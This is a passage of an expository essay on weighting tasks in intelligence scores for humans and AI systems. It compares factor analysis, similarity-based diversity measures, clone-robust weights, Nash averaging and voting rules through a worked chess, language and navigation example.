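*Just one g* tested this directly. The 436 participants were mostly adult twins who had grown up apart, together with their spouses and relatives. They took 42 tests from three batteries whose developers had different ideas about intelligence. Johnson and colleagues fitted group factors and a general factor within each battery, then estimated the correlations between the general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

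Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the test in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. All the correlations were at least 0.95 except those with a battery of four very similar pattern-completion tasks, which fell as low as 0.77. This case most resembles a list with several entries for chess.

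Floyd and colleagues compared pairs of children's intelligence tests in five samples of 83 to 200 children and adolescents. They predicted that every correlation between general factors would be above 0.95, but the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

A common objection is that the batteries agree because they contain much the same material. Johnson and colleagues replied that no task appeared in more than one of their three batteries. The two most similar tests were multiple-choice vocabulary tests that used different words. But all three batteries tested vocabulary and arithmetic. The researchers also found correlations across batteries that their model had missed, including ones for number skills, memory span, speed and word knowledge. These correlations show that the batteries shared some content, although allowing for them did not lower the correlations between the general factors.

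Shared aims are harder to rule out. The developers of all three batteries wanted to cover a wide range of human abilities and avoided filling a battery with near-identical tests. Jensen (1986) states in *g* that general factors agree closely across batteries if the tests are fairly numerous and varied. This agreement is good evidence that g doesn't depend on whose tests one uses. But judging whether tests are varied requires some idea of which tests are alike, so an evaluator can't use the finding to decide how to count domains.

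Small batteries of randomly chosen tests measure the general factor less accurately. Major drew batteries at random from the 42 tests in the twin study, added another test to each, and correlated each battery's first principal component with the general factor from the full set. With two, four and eight randomly chosen tests, the average correlations were 0.81, 0.89 and 0.93. These correlations are slightly inflated because the tests in each small battery also belong to the full set.

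The loadings of individual tests varied much more. Major inserted a test of copying patterns with blocks into thirty different two-test batteries, and its loading ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 depending on the other tests in the battery. A test of calculation had higher loadings in a battery that contained two other tests with numbers. Weights based on loadings in a small battery therefore give a test more weight when the battery also contains near-copies of it, as expected from the chess example.

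A high correlation between two general factors also leaves room for reversed rankings. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that two randomly chosen agents swap places between two measures with correlation r is

chance of a reversal = arccos(r) ÷ π

| Correlation between the two measures | Pairs in reverse order |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.77 | 22% |

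The correlations reported for the batteries are between factors, which exclude the random error in each person's results, so rankings based on actual scores would reverse more often. In the population of the chess example, the equally weighted score and the score that is 75% chess correlate at 0.87. Most psychologists would call that strong agreement, but the two scores still rank A and B in opposite orders.

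### Factors describe populations

Correlations between tests depend on who takes them. If A and B are the only agents, chess correlates at −1 with both language and navigation, because the agent that is better at chess is worse at the other two. A single factor explains these results perfectly, and a high score on it means being bad at chess. Adding a third agent that scores 0.1 on everything makes the correlations with chess positive, at 0.16 for language and 0.24 for navigation. The results of A and B now look more like the product of a general ability, even though neither agent has changed.

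The same thing can happen with AI systems from different years. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains of the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, and the same in the other three. Across these two models, the seven domains correlate perfectly. The correlations would be weaker in a larger collection of old and new models, but if newer models are better at most things, every test will correlate with release date and so with every other test. A general factor in such data might represent a shared ability, or mainly how much computing power and training data the developers used. Comparing models of similar age and size would help separate these explanations.

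Performance on different tasks seems less correlated in other populations of AI systems. Hernández-Orallo cites a competition for programs that play video games, in which different algorithms did best on different games. If tasks correlated strongly, a program that was better overall would usually solve any game that a worse one could solve. The programs did not follow this pattern, which suggests the general factor was weak among them.

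Factor analysis also can't measure the importance of anything that all the agents have in common. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new memories, so in a population of such models memory storage has no variance and can't have a loading. It would get no weight until some models could store memories and others couldn't, even though the lack of it is arguably their most serious defect. Human data have the same limitation, because psychologists can't use a task that every healthy adult can do to study how adults differ.

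Hernández-Orallo points out that a high score on the general factor, g, doesn't show whether an agent does well on everything or always fails a particular set of tasks. Agents with such gaps would be uncommon in a population with a strong general factor, but an individual agent could still have them.

Whether g is a real property of individuals is a separate dispute. Sarraf and colleagues explain that g causes the correlations between tests in a reflective model, but only summarizes them in a formative model, as a price index summarizes prices without causing them. In the mutualism model, which is formative, separate mental processes strengthen each other as a person develops, so results on different tests come to correlate even though no single ability causes them to.

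Sarraf and colleagues propose that people have both kinds of g, a causal one connected with reasoning and a summary one connected with knowledge. They analyzed four large genetic studies and concluded that the summary kind is "weak but discriminable". If g is a cause, an evaluator can bring the weights closer to the right answer by using a better battery of tests. But if g is a summary, changing the tests changes what it summarizes, and there may be no right answer.

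### Intelligence as a cluster

To explain why abilities go together, Reynolds suggests that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, an idea philosophers developed to make sense of biological species. Members of a species share many traits because common ancestry and interbreeding keep the traits together, although no single trait defines the species and its boundaries may be vague. Reynolds thinks an intelligent agent similarly has a set of abilities, along with mechanisms that keep them working when conditions change. For example, a tired person who can't hold much in mind may rely more on long-term knowledge.

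On this view, abilities that do more to hold the cluster together should count for more. Reynolds combines two sources of evidence:

weight of a domain = λ × (its loading on g ÷ sum of all loadings) + (1 − λ) × (its structural importance ÷ sum of all structural importance)

The loadings come from human test results. Structural importance is a judgement about which abilities, such as long-term memory, other abilities depend on. He recommends trying values of λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reporting how much the score changes.

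His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, and 7% for memory storage. With all ten weights, GPT-5's published results total 63.9% instead of 57%, and GPT-4's total 29.8% instead of 27%.

The increase for GPT-5 is surprising, because Reynolds's main objection to equal weights is that they penalize systems too little for being unable to form lasting memories. His own weights reduce that penalty by lowering memory storage from 10% of the total to 7%. He splits what the psychological theory treats as one ability into two and gives each part half the weight.

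Invariance requires the weight to be divided like this, but the formula does not ensure it. Suppose storage and retrieval each kept the full loading and structural importance of the combined ability. This is plausible, since a test of storage and a test of retrieval could each have as high a loading as a test that combines them. Their raw weights would then be 14 each instead of 7, and the ten raw weights would sum to 114. After rescaling, memory would have 25% of the total, and GPT-5 would score 58.5%.

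The same happens in the running example. If chess, language and navigation have equal loadings and equal structural importance, each has a weight of 1/3. Splitting chess into openings, middlegames and endgames with the same values gives each of the five domains a weight of 1/5. A then leads by 0.70 to 0.48, as in a plain average.

Reynolds presents his weights as a starting point and hopes that experiments on AI systems will improve them. In one kind of experiment, researchers would weaken a single ability and measure the average drop in performance across all the other domains. A larger drop would indicate a more central ability. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows which domains depend on the weakened ability.

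Averaging over the other domains, however, makes the result depend on the list of domains. Suppose that weakening any part of chess lowers each of the other parts by 0.8 times as much, and that all other effects are 0.1. When chess is a single domain, chess, language and navigation each have a centrality of 0.1, so weights proportional to centrality are equal. After chess is split into three parts, each part has a centrality of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.45, mostly because of its effects on the other two parts, while language and navigation stay at 0.1. Chess now has 87% of the weight, even more than in the principal component.

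On the cluster view, tests should also check whether abilities last. Reynolds proposes measuring whether an agent keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses under altered conditions, whether it remembers what it learned after one, three and seven days, and whether it corrects its own mistakes. The measures of memory and self-correction average over taught items or tasks, so regrouping those into domains doesn't change the scores, though adding copies of them could.

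The measure of an agent's pattern compares domain scores before and after a change in conditions. It converts their correlation r to (1 + r) ÷ 2, so that 1 means the pattern is unchanged. If B's language score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the testers remove its usual tools, and its other scores stay the same, the measure is 0.77 with three domains. It rises to 0.85 if chess is split into three domains, because more of the scores are then unchanged. Reynolds suggests 0.85 as a rough sign of a robust profile, so splitting chess would bring B to about that level even though its language score had halved.

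## Sharing weight among similar tasks

Group factors still sort tests into groups, so the evaluator has to decide how many groups there are. The alternative is to let similar tasks share weight without grouping them. This requires a numerical similarity for each pair of tasks, which might come from their descriptions, from transfer or from correlations. Suppose for now that we have these similarities.

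### The effective number of tests

An average over several tests varies less from agent to agent than a single test does, but the reduction is smaller if the tests correlate. Suppose that scores on each test have a variance of 1 and that every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. The average of n such tests has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n, while the average of m unrelated tests has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal shows how many unrelated tests the n correlated ones are worth:

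effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three chess tests that correlate at 0.9 count as 3 ÷ 2.8 = 1.07 tests. A hundred count as 1.11, and the total stays below 1/r = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 however many are added.

If language and navigation count as one test each and are unrelated to everything else, the list counts as 3.07 tests. Chess then gets 1.07 ÷ 3.07 = 0.349 of the weight, and B leads A by 0.593 to 0.574. Adding more chess tests of this kind could not raise its weight above 0.357, so B would stay ahead.

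The formula applies only when every pair of tests correlates equally. Ecologists have a more general method, because they face the same problem when they count species.

### Diversity among similar species

A meadow with ten very different plants is more diverse than one with ten kinds of grass, but a simple count of species gives 10 for both. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a measure that also uses the similarity Zᵢⱼ between each pair of species, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If pᵢ is the share of the community that belongs to species i, then

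diversity of order 2 = 1 ÷ (sum of pᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ over all i and j)

The sum is the average similarity between two individuals picked at random. For n species with equal shares and the same similarity r between every pair, its reciprocal equals the effective number of tests.

There are other orders of diversity, which differ in how much they emphasize common species. They all use what Leinster and Cobbold call the ordinariness of a species, its average similarity to a random member of the community:

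(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₙpₙ

diversity of order q = (sum of pᵢ × (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1) over all i)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, rare species matter as much as common ones. As q goes to infinity, the diversity approaches 1 divided by the highest ordinariness of any species present.

Merging two identical species never changes the diversity, and merging nearly identical ones changes it only slightly. Leinster and Cobbold consider three unrelated species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If biologists reclassify the third as two unrelated species with shares of 0.3 each, the diversity of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If they instead assign the two new species a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75.

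The shares are the weights of the tasks, so an evaluator can choose them. A natural choice is the weights that make the list as diverse as possible. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. Equal shares would make the pond two-thirds frog, so the most diverse mixture is closer to a quarter for each frog species and half for the newt. The paper proves that some mixture maximizes the diversity of every order q at once, so the evaluator does not have to choose q.

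In simple cases, one can find this mixture by solving a set of linear equations, written Zw = 1:

Zᵢ₁w₁ + Zᵢ₂w₂ + … + Zᵢₙwₙ = 1, for every task i

For each task, its similarities to all tasks in the list, each multiplied by the corresponding task's weight w, must add up to 1. A task that is very similar to others gets much of this total from them, so it needs less weight of its own. The weights sum to the magnitude of the list, which *Scalably computing metric magnitude* (2026) describes as an "effective number of points". Dividing each w by the magnitude gives weights that sum to 1.

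If three chess tasks have similarities of 0.9 to one another and all other pairs of tasks have similarities of 0, each chess task's weight w satisfies w + 0.9w + 0.9w = 1, so w = 0.357. Language and navigation each get a weight of 1. The five tasks therefore count as 3.07 tasks, and chess again has 0.349 of the total weight. With equal weights of 1/5, the diversity of order 2 would be only 2.40.

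The same equations work when the other similarities are not zero. Suppose we use the correlations from the factor analysis example as similarities (0.9 within chess and 0.3 for all other pairs). Chess then gets 35.6% of the weight, compared with 75% in the first principal component, and B leads by 0.590 to 0.578. B stays ahead no matter how many chess tests with these correlations we add.

Sharing weight protects a score against redundant tasks, but it gives unusual tasks a lot of weight even if they are worthless. Guessing the results of fair roulette, for example, has nothing in common with chess, language or navigation, so adding it to the list would give it 1 ÷ 4.07, or about a quarter, of the total weight. Badly designed tests also gain weight, because random errors lower their correlations with all the others.

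### Negative weights

Suppose middlegames have a similarity of 0.8 to both openings and endgames, and openings have a similarity of 0.7 to endgames. Solving Zw = 1 gives weights of 0.476 for openings, 0.238 for middlegames and 0.476 for endgames. Middlegames get less weight because they are more similar to the other two tasks than those tasks are to each other. With other similarities, the solution can contain negative numbers.

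If we raise the two similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, the solution becomes 1.25 for openings, −1.25 for middlegames and 1.25 for endgames. With language and navigation on the list, middlegames have a weight of −0.385. If A improved its middlegames from 0.9 to 1.0, its total would fall by about 0.04, which is absurd for a measure of intelligence.

The cause is a chain, in which middlegames are more similar to both openings and endgames than openings and endgames are to each other. Similarities taken from a tree, such as a taxonomy of species, contain no such chains. *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (2022) uses only similarities that fit a tree and notes that other cases are more complex. The similarities in the example, 0.9 within chess and 0 elsewhere, fit a tree, but those between real tasks often won't.

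One remedy is to maximize diversity without allowing negative weights. Leinster describes a procedure that solves the equations for every subset of the tasks, discards solutions with negative weights, and keeps the subset with the largest magnitude. Here it drops middlegames and gives openings and endgames a weight of 0.588 each. An agent then can't lose points by improving, but it also can't gain any by playing better middlegames. Leinster and Meckes acknowledge that maximizing diversity can eliminate some species.

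Another option is to stretch all the distances between tasks, which lowers their similarities, until every weight is positive. According to *Scalably computing metric magnitude*, this often requires so much stretching that many tasks have w close to 1. The weights are then nearly equal, as in a plain average.

### What near-copies should get

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, take the opposite approach and first decide how weights should behave. They wanted a benchmark, a set of tests for AI systems, to benefit from every new task even if the task partly repeats an old one. Their method starts from distances between tasks and has to satisfy five axioms:

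- Positivity: every task gets some weight.
- Symmetry: if tasks can trade places without changing any of the distances, they get equal weights.
- Fairness among near-copies: two tasks that are close enough together get nearly equal weights, whatever else is on the list.
- Continuity: moving every task slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of tasks beyond a certain distance from it.

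Positivity rules out giving middlegames zero weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer include fairness because an adversary could otherwise design a near-copy of a task that takes all the weight from the original.

They also considered a stronger axiom, which says that when a cluster of near-copies replaces a task, the cluster's total weight should stay almost exactly the same as the original task's. Together with symmetry, this axiom contradicts fairness, even though it sounds like what an evaluator wants.

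To see why, we can start with one language task and one chess task. By symmetry, each has a weight of 1/2. If we replace the chess task with two near-copies that are equally far from the language task, each copy gets 1/4. If we then replace one copy with two tasks that are much closer still to each other, they have to share its 1/4, so the three chess tasks have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

The three chess tasks could instead form a tiny equilateral triangle, with every corner equally far from the language task. Symmetry then requires that each chess task get a weight of 1/6. The distances between the chess tasks can be as small as we like in both arrangements, so the difference between the arrangements can be negligible, but the first chess task gets 1/4 in the first arrangement and 1/6 in the second. The first arrangement also gives one chess task twice the weight of another that is almost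 identical to it.

Solving Zw = 1 can give nearly identical tasks uneven weights. If the first chess task has a similarity of 0.99 to the other two, and those have a similarity of 0.9999 to each other, the weights are 0.250, 0.126 and 0.126. *Maximum diversity and weighting for invariants of periodic time series* (2025) proves, for a large class of spaces, that this weighting changes continuously with the set of points wherever its total does. This continuity applies to groups of neighbouring points, so it doesn't guarantee that near-copies get similar weights.

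Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and give up the stronger axiom. In their method, adding a near-copy of a task may lower the weight of every task near it, not only the one it copies.

### Overlapping balls

Their method treats each task as a point in space and draws a ball of radius r around it. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes:

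weight of task x = (1 ÷ V) × ∫ 1/c(z) dz, over all locations z in the ball around x

V is the volume that the balls cover together, and c(z) is the number of balls that contain location z. A near-copy of a task has almost the same ball as the original, so adding it hardly increases V, and the two tasks share nearly all their votes. A task with no others nearby shares none of its votes.

In one dimension, the balls are intervals and the weights are easy to calculate. Suppose openings are at 0, middlegames at 0.2, endgames at 0.4, language at 10 and navigation at 20, and r is 1. The chess intervals run from −1 to 1, from −0.8 to 1.2 and from −0.6 to 1.4, and together cover a length of 2.4. Language and navigation cover 2 each. Chess therefore has 2.4 ÷ 6.4 = 0.375 of the weight, and A leads by 0.588 to 0.581.

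B led when chess was a single task, so splitting it still reverses this close ranking. If the chess tasks are instead at 0, 0.05 and 0.1, together they cover only 2.1. Chess then gets a weight of 0.344, and B leads by 0.595 to 0.572. B stays ahead as long as openings and endgames are less than a third of the radius apart.

Within chess, the first arrangement gives openings and endgames 0.130 each and middlegames 0.115. The weights are close because most locations in the chess intervals lie in all three intervals. The proof of fairness uses the same idea. If two tasks are a small distance δ apart, a ball of radius r − δ around one of them lies inside the balls of radius r around both, and every location in this smaller ball gives both tasks the same share of its vote. Only locations in the thin shell outside it can make the tasks' weights differ. In n dimensions, the difference is at most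 4nδ/r when δ is small.

An exact copy can still change the total, because the stronger axiom has been given up. Suppose A scores 1.0 on openings, 0.9 on middlegames and 0.8 on endgames, and someone adds an exact copy of the endgame task at 0.4. The chess tasks still cover 2.4, so the weight of chess stays at 0.375. But endgames' share of that weight rises from 35% to 47%, because the copy also takes votes from openings and middlegames. A's total falls from 0.5875 to 0.5807, just below B's 0.5813.

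### Calculating the weights

The balls around n tasks can divide the space into as many as 2ⁿ regions, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling instead:

1. For each task, pick k random locations in its ball.
2. At each location, count the tasks whose balls contain it, and call this number c.
3. Average 1/c over the k locations.
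4. Divide each task's average by the sum of the averages for all tasks.

They prove that every estimate is within ε of the true weight, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

k ≥ (n² − 1)² ÷ (2ε²n²) × ln(2n/δ)

In this formula, δ is the accepted chance of failure, not a distance. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 610,000 locations per task for five tasks and about 415 million per task for a hundred. With a hundred tasks, an error of 0.01 would be as large as the average weight. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. A second algorithm estimates the weight of a single task, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of tasks.

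The required number of samples does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the weights do. If each task is surrounded by a ball of radius 1, a task 0.2 away from an existing one adds 10% to the volume in one dimension and about 69% in 100 dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. Methods that place tasks in a space often use hundreds of dimensions, so near-copies have to be extremely close before they share most of their weight.

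The proofs also require Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Suppose instead that we measure distance by adding the horizontal and vertical differences, and take three tasks at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Every pair is 1 apart, so by symmetry each task should get a third of the weight. But with a radius of 1, the balls are diamonds, and some pairs overlap more than others, so the weights are 0.354, 0.354 and 0.292.

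This limits which similarities an evaluator can use. A correlation r between two tests converts into a Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2r). Transfer between tasks is harder to convert because it can be stronger in one direction than in the other, while a distance must be the same in both. Berriaud and Wattenhofer would like a method that uses only the table of distances and no surrounding space, but leave finding one to future work.

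### Dividing up the whole space

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a simpler way to share weight. The paper is about training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to learn a reward function, which is a rule for scoring answers. Including many similar answers in the data can change the rule that the standard algorithm learns.

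Their solution starts with a space S of all possible answers. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of S that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. This region is its Voronoi cell. The same method works for tasks:

Voronoi weight of task x = volume of S closest to x ÷ total volume of S

Procaccia and colleagues show that this weighting is like estimating the result for every possible answer, with each answer in the data representing those similar to it. For tasks, the volume of S then acts as a base measure, and the evaluator only has to test a sample of them.

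One test of the method used descriptions of Paris written by a language model and simulated judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard algorithm, adding near-copies changed the highest-rated topic from romance to art. With Voronoi weights, the average ratings of the three topics barely changed. This was a single constructed case, and the paper makes no claim about how common near-copies are in real data.

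Voronoi weighting can give near-copies very different weights. In an example from the paper, S is a unit square with answers at three of its corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) gives the copy 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that this violates fairness, and that the weights jump when near-copies become exact copies. As the copy moves along the edge towards the original, the original's weight shrinks towards zero, but if the two coincide, ties are split evenly and each gets about 0.19.

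Procaccia and colleagues have a partial defence, because they assume that people value similar answers similarly. If an agent also gets nearly the same result on two near-copies, it hardly matters which of them has the weight. In the example, the pair's combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420. The defence fails if an agent does much better on the copy than on the original, perhaps because its developers trained it on the copy. Fairness therefore matters most when someone is trying to manipulate the score.

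The choice of S is a more serious problem for an intelligence score. Take the five tasks on a line again:

| Space | Chess | Language | Navigation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 20 | 0.260 | 0.490 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.645 |
| From −10 to 30 | 0.380 | 0.245 | 0.375 | 0.590 | 0.573 |

Extending the space by 10 at both ends puts A ahead, although no task has moved. In the longer space, openings get a weight of 0.253 and middlegames only 0.005, because openings are next to a large empty region. Procaccia and colleagues report that several choices of S gave similar results in the Paris experiment. But it is unclear where the space of all possible tasks ends, and extending it adds the most weight to the tasks at its edges.

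### The distance and the radius

Balls need no outer boundary, but the evaluator has to choose their radius. The next table uses the same five positions, with chess tasks at 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Radius | Weight of chess | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.480 |
| 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.606 | 0.565 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.588 | 0.581 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.577 | 0.590 |
| 100 | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.491 |

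With a very small radius, no balls overlap and the score is a plain average of the five tasks. The weights are also nearly equal when the radius is very large, because almost all the balls overlap. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that equal weights can therefore mean either that all tasks are equally different or that they are all alike. They also prove that averaging the weights over a range of radii satisfies their axioms, but someone still has to choose the range and how much each radius counts.

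Clear cases can narrow the choice of radius. Mirrored endgames should share nearly all their weight with ordinary ones, and chess should share none with language. If mirrored endgames are at a distance of 0.02 from ordinary ones, every radius from 0.5 to 4.8 meets both conditions, with an overlap of at least 98% for the endgames. But within that range, A leads if the radius is below 1.2 and B leads if it is above.

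Leinster and Cobbold's method has a similar setting, the constant u in the formula they suggest for turning a distance d into a similarity, Z = e^(−ud). Suppose u = 1 gives the chess tasks a similarity of 0.9 and the other tasks are too far away to matter. B then leads by 0.593 to 0.574. Doubling u lowers the similarity to 0.81 and leaves B narrowly ahead. Tripling it lowers the similarity to 0.73 and puts A ahead.

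The choice of distance matters even more. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave it to the user and refer to research on transfer, including the probe network of Achille and colleagues. Leinster and Cobbold show the effect of such a choice using data on butterflies from a rainforest in Ecuador. If all species are treated as unrelated, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at every order q. If species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, a value Leinster and Cobbold call arbitrary, the understorey is more diverse at every order above about 1.

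They anticipate the objection that such choices make diversity subjective, and accept it. A community can be genetically diverse but functionally uniform, and they see no contradiction in measuring both kinds of diversity. Likewise, two games may have similar rules but demand different abilities. This flexibility is useful to ecologists because their question usually determines which kind of diversity matters. But a single intelligence score requires choosing one kind of similarity, and this choice can decide whether A or B scores higher.

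## Deriving weights from the results of agents on tasks

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which doesn't require choosing a distance between tasks. It uses only a table of how well each agent did on each task. Two tasks count as copies if every agent in the table does equally well on both.

### A game between agents and tasks

The weights come from a game between two imaginary players:

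1. Put the results for every task on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. One player chooses a mix of agents, such as 40% A and 60% B. The other chooses a mix of tasks.
3. Calculate the average score of that mix of agents on that mix of tasks. The agent player tries to make it high, and the task player tries to make it low.
4. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes such that neither player could do better by changing only their own.
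5. If there are several equilibria, take the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the shares most evenly.

The task player's mix supplies the weights. If qⱼ is the share of task j and Sᵢⱼ is agent i's result on it, then

score of agent i = sum of qⱼ × Sᵢⱼ over all tasks j

(In the original version, each player chooses a mix of agents and a mix of tasks. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, prove that the simpler game gives the same result.)

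In the running example, the task player never chooses language because navigation keeps scores lower. A scores 0.4 on both, but B scores 0.8 on language and 0.7 on navigation. If chess has weight q and navigation has weight 1 − q, A scores 0.4 + 0.5q and B scores 0.7 − 0.4q. The task player minimizes the higher of these two scores by making them equal, at q = 1/3. The weights are therefore 1/3 for chess, 0 for language and 2/3 for navigation, and A and B both score 0.567.

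If chess is split into three tasks on which A always scores 0.9 and B always scores 0.3, moving weight among them changes neither agent's score, so any division of the original 1/3 is an equilibrium. Entropy is greatest when the division is even, so each task gets 1/9, and the agents still tie at 0.567. In a plain average, the same split put A ahead by 0.70 to 0.48.

This protection depends on the parts having identical results. The table shows what happens when their results differ, when two domains merge, and when a new agent C joins with scores of 0.9 on chess, 0.1 on language and 0.9 on navigation.

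| Change to the example | Chess | Language | Navigation | Score of every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| A scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on the three parts of chess | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
| Language and navigation merged into their average | 0.368 | 0.632 (merged) | – | 0.584 |
| Agent C added | 0.377 | 0.390 | 0.234 | 0.588 |

In the second row, all the weight on chess goes to endgames, A's weakest part. In the third, the task player can no longer choose navigation without language. Nash averaging therefore doesn't have split-merge invariance, even though exact copies have no effect in this example.

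### Copies when there are several equilibria

Balduzzi and colleagues present invariance to copies as a theorem. They prove that adding a copy leaves the set of equilibria the same, apart from how the copies divide their weight. But they don't prove that the entropy rule picks the same equilibrium from the larger set, and the rule may pick a different one.

Suppose agent D joins A and B and scores 0.95 on every task. The agent player always chooses D, and the task player can't lower D's score by changing tasks, so every mix of tasks is part of an equilibrium. The entropy rule then picks equal weights, which makes it a plain average again, at least for the agents below first place. A scores 0.567 and B scores 0.600. If chess is listed three times, the rule gives each of the five tasks a weight of 1/5, and A leads B by 0.70 to 0.48.

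Near-copies can do more damage. Suppose someone adds a mirrored chess task on which D scores 0.94 and the others score as they do on ordinary chess. The mirrored task is now D's weakest, so it gets all the weight. A's overall score is then 0.90 and B's is 0.30.

Many near-copies of a task do no harm under Nash averaging. In the paper's example, three agents score 76, 85 and 99 on one task and 77, 84 and 98 on a variant of it. Adding the variant reverses the order of the agents in a plain average, but Nash averaging gives the variant no weight, so their scores stay the same. This result depends on the agents' particular scores, whereas the methods that share weight according to distance were designed to handle near-copies.

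### Humans and programs on Atari games

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The agents included learning programs, a human, and baselines that acted at random or did nothing. The best programs had seemed better than humans by the usual averages, but humans tied for first place with several programs under Nash averaging. They attributed the difference to the collection having too many games that suited the programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

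This result covers only the programs of 2018, and even for them the tie was weak evidence that humans were as good overall. Every agent with a positive share in the equilibrium mix gets the same score, as A and B do in the running example, and an agent can earn a share by doing well on a few games that the others find hard. The researchers also used a solver that does not necessarily find the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, so another equilibrium might have ranked the agents below first place differently.

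### Weights that depend on the competition

Agent C makes up only 6.5% of the equilibrium mix of agents, but adding it raises the weight of language from 0 to 0.390. C is good at chess and navigation, so the task player puts weight on language to keep C's score down. Adding a weak agent that scores 0.1 on everything changed the correlations in factor analysis, but it does not change these weights because the agent player never chooses it.

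Lanctot and colleagues found the same dependence in real data. With eight programs and 54 Atari games, Nash averaging gave weight to only four games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. After they added a human and an agent that acts at random, the method again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Each time, the other 50 games did not affect the scores.

They also tested 25 language models on the eight tasks of AgentBench, a benchmark for models that act as agents. GPT-4 came first on seven of the tasks. Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to the eighth, online shopping, and the rest to household tasks. Under these weights, GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

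Such weights can help show where the strongest agents are vulnerable, but they can make the score almost as severe as the minimum. On the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, the task player would put all the weight on memory storage, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, as they do under the minimum.

A small improvement by one agent can also cause a large change in another agent's score. Suppose B's chess score rises from 0.3 to 0.69. Chess then has a weight of 0.588, and A and B tie at 0.694. If B's chess score rises further to 0.71, navigation becomes B's weakest task and gets all the weight. B then scores 0.70, and A falls from 0.694 to 0.40.

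Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way, but they prove that an equilibrium remains nearly optimal for both players when the results change slightly. They also acknowledge that the method can't detect a difference between tasks unless it affects the results of the agents in the table. If A scored 0.9 and B scored 0.3 on composing music, the method would treat music as a copy of chess. The two would share a weight of 1/3 until someone tested an agent that was good at only one of them.

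The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Lanctot and colleagues note that with raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to the skiing game, where every agent's score is below −10,000. Rescaling each game by the lowest and highest results avoids this, but those results also depend on which agents took part.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. The tasks' scores don't need a common scale, because the rule never compares a chess score with a language score. But the rule ignores how large the differences are, so A's lead of 0.6 on chess would count no more than a lead of 0.01.

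In the running example, language and navigation vote for B and chess votes for A, so B wins two to one. If chess is listed three times, A wins three to two. Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage, and object that a method which ignores copied tasks leaves "no mechanism to weight the importance of tasks". An evaluator who thinks chess matters three times as much as language can give it three votes, but Nash averaging would cancel the extra two.

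The objection is right about Nash averaging, which uses only the results and ignores the evaluator's priorities. But an evaluator could express importance without repeating tasks, by stating the weights openly and having the copies of a task share its weight, as they do when the weights come from what people pay for each task. No method can determine from the results alone whether someone repeated chess because it matters or by accident.

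Voting gave steadier results than Nash averaging on the Atari games. Rainbow, one of the eight programs, which combines several earlier learning methods, ranked first under all nine voting rules tested. After the researchers added the human and the random agent, Rainbow still beat every other agent on a majority of games, and the order of the original eight barely changed. Under Nash averaging, Rainbow was in a four-way tie both before and after the two were added.

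### Copied agents and copied tasks

Voting theory has a copy invariance called independence of clones, but it concerns the candidates, which here are the agents. Suppose B's developer submits a second version, B′, that is slightly better than B at navigation and slightly worse at language. If only first places count, B′ takes B's navigation vote, so A, B and B′ have one vote each and B no longer wins. Rules such as ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries prevent this. They treat agents as clones if no voter ranks another agent between them, so the clones' results needn't be identical.

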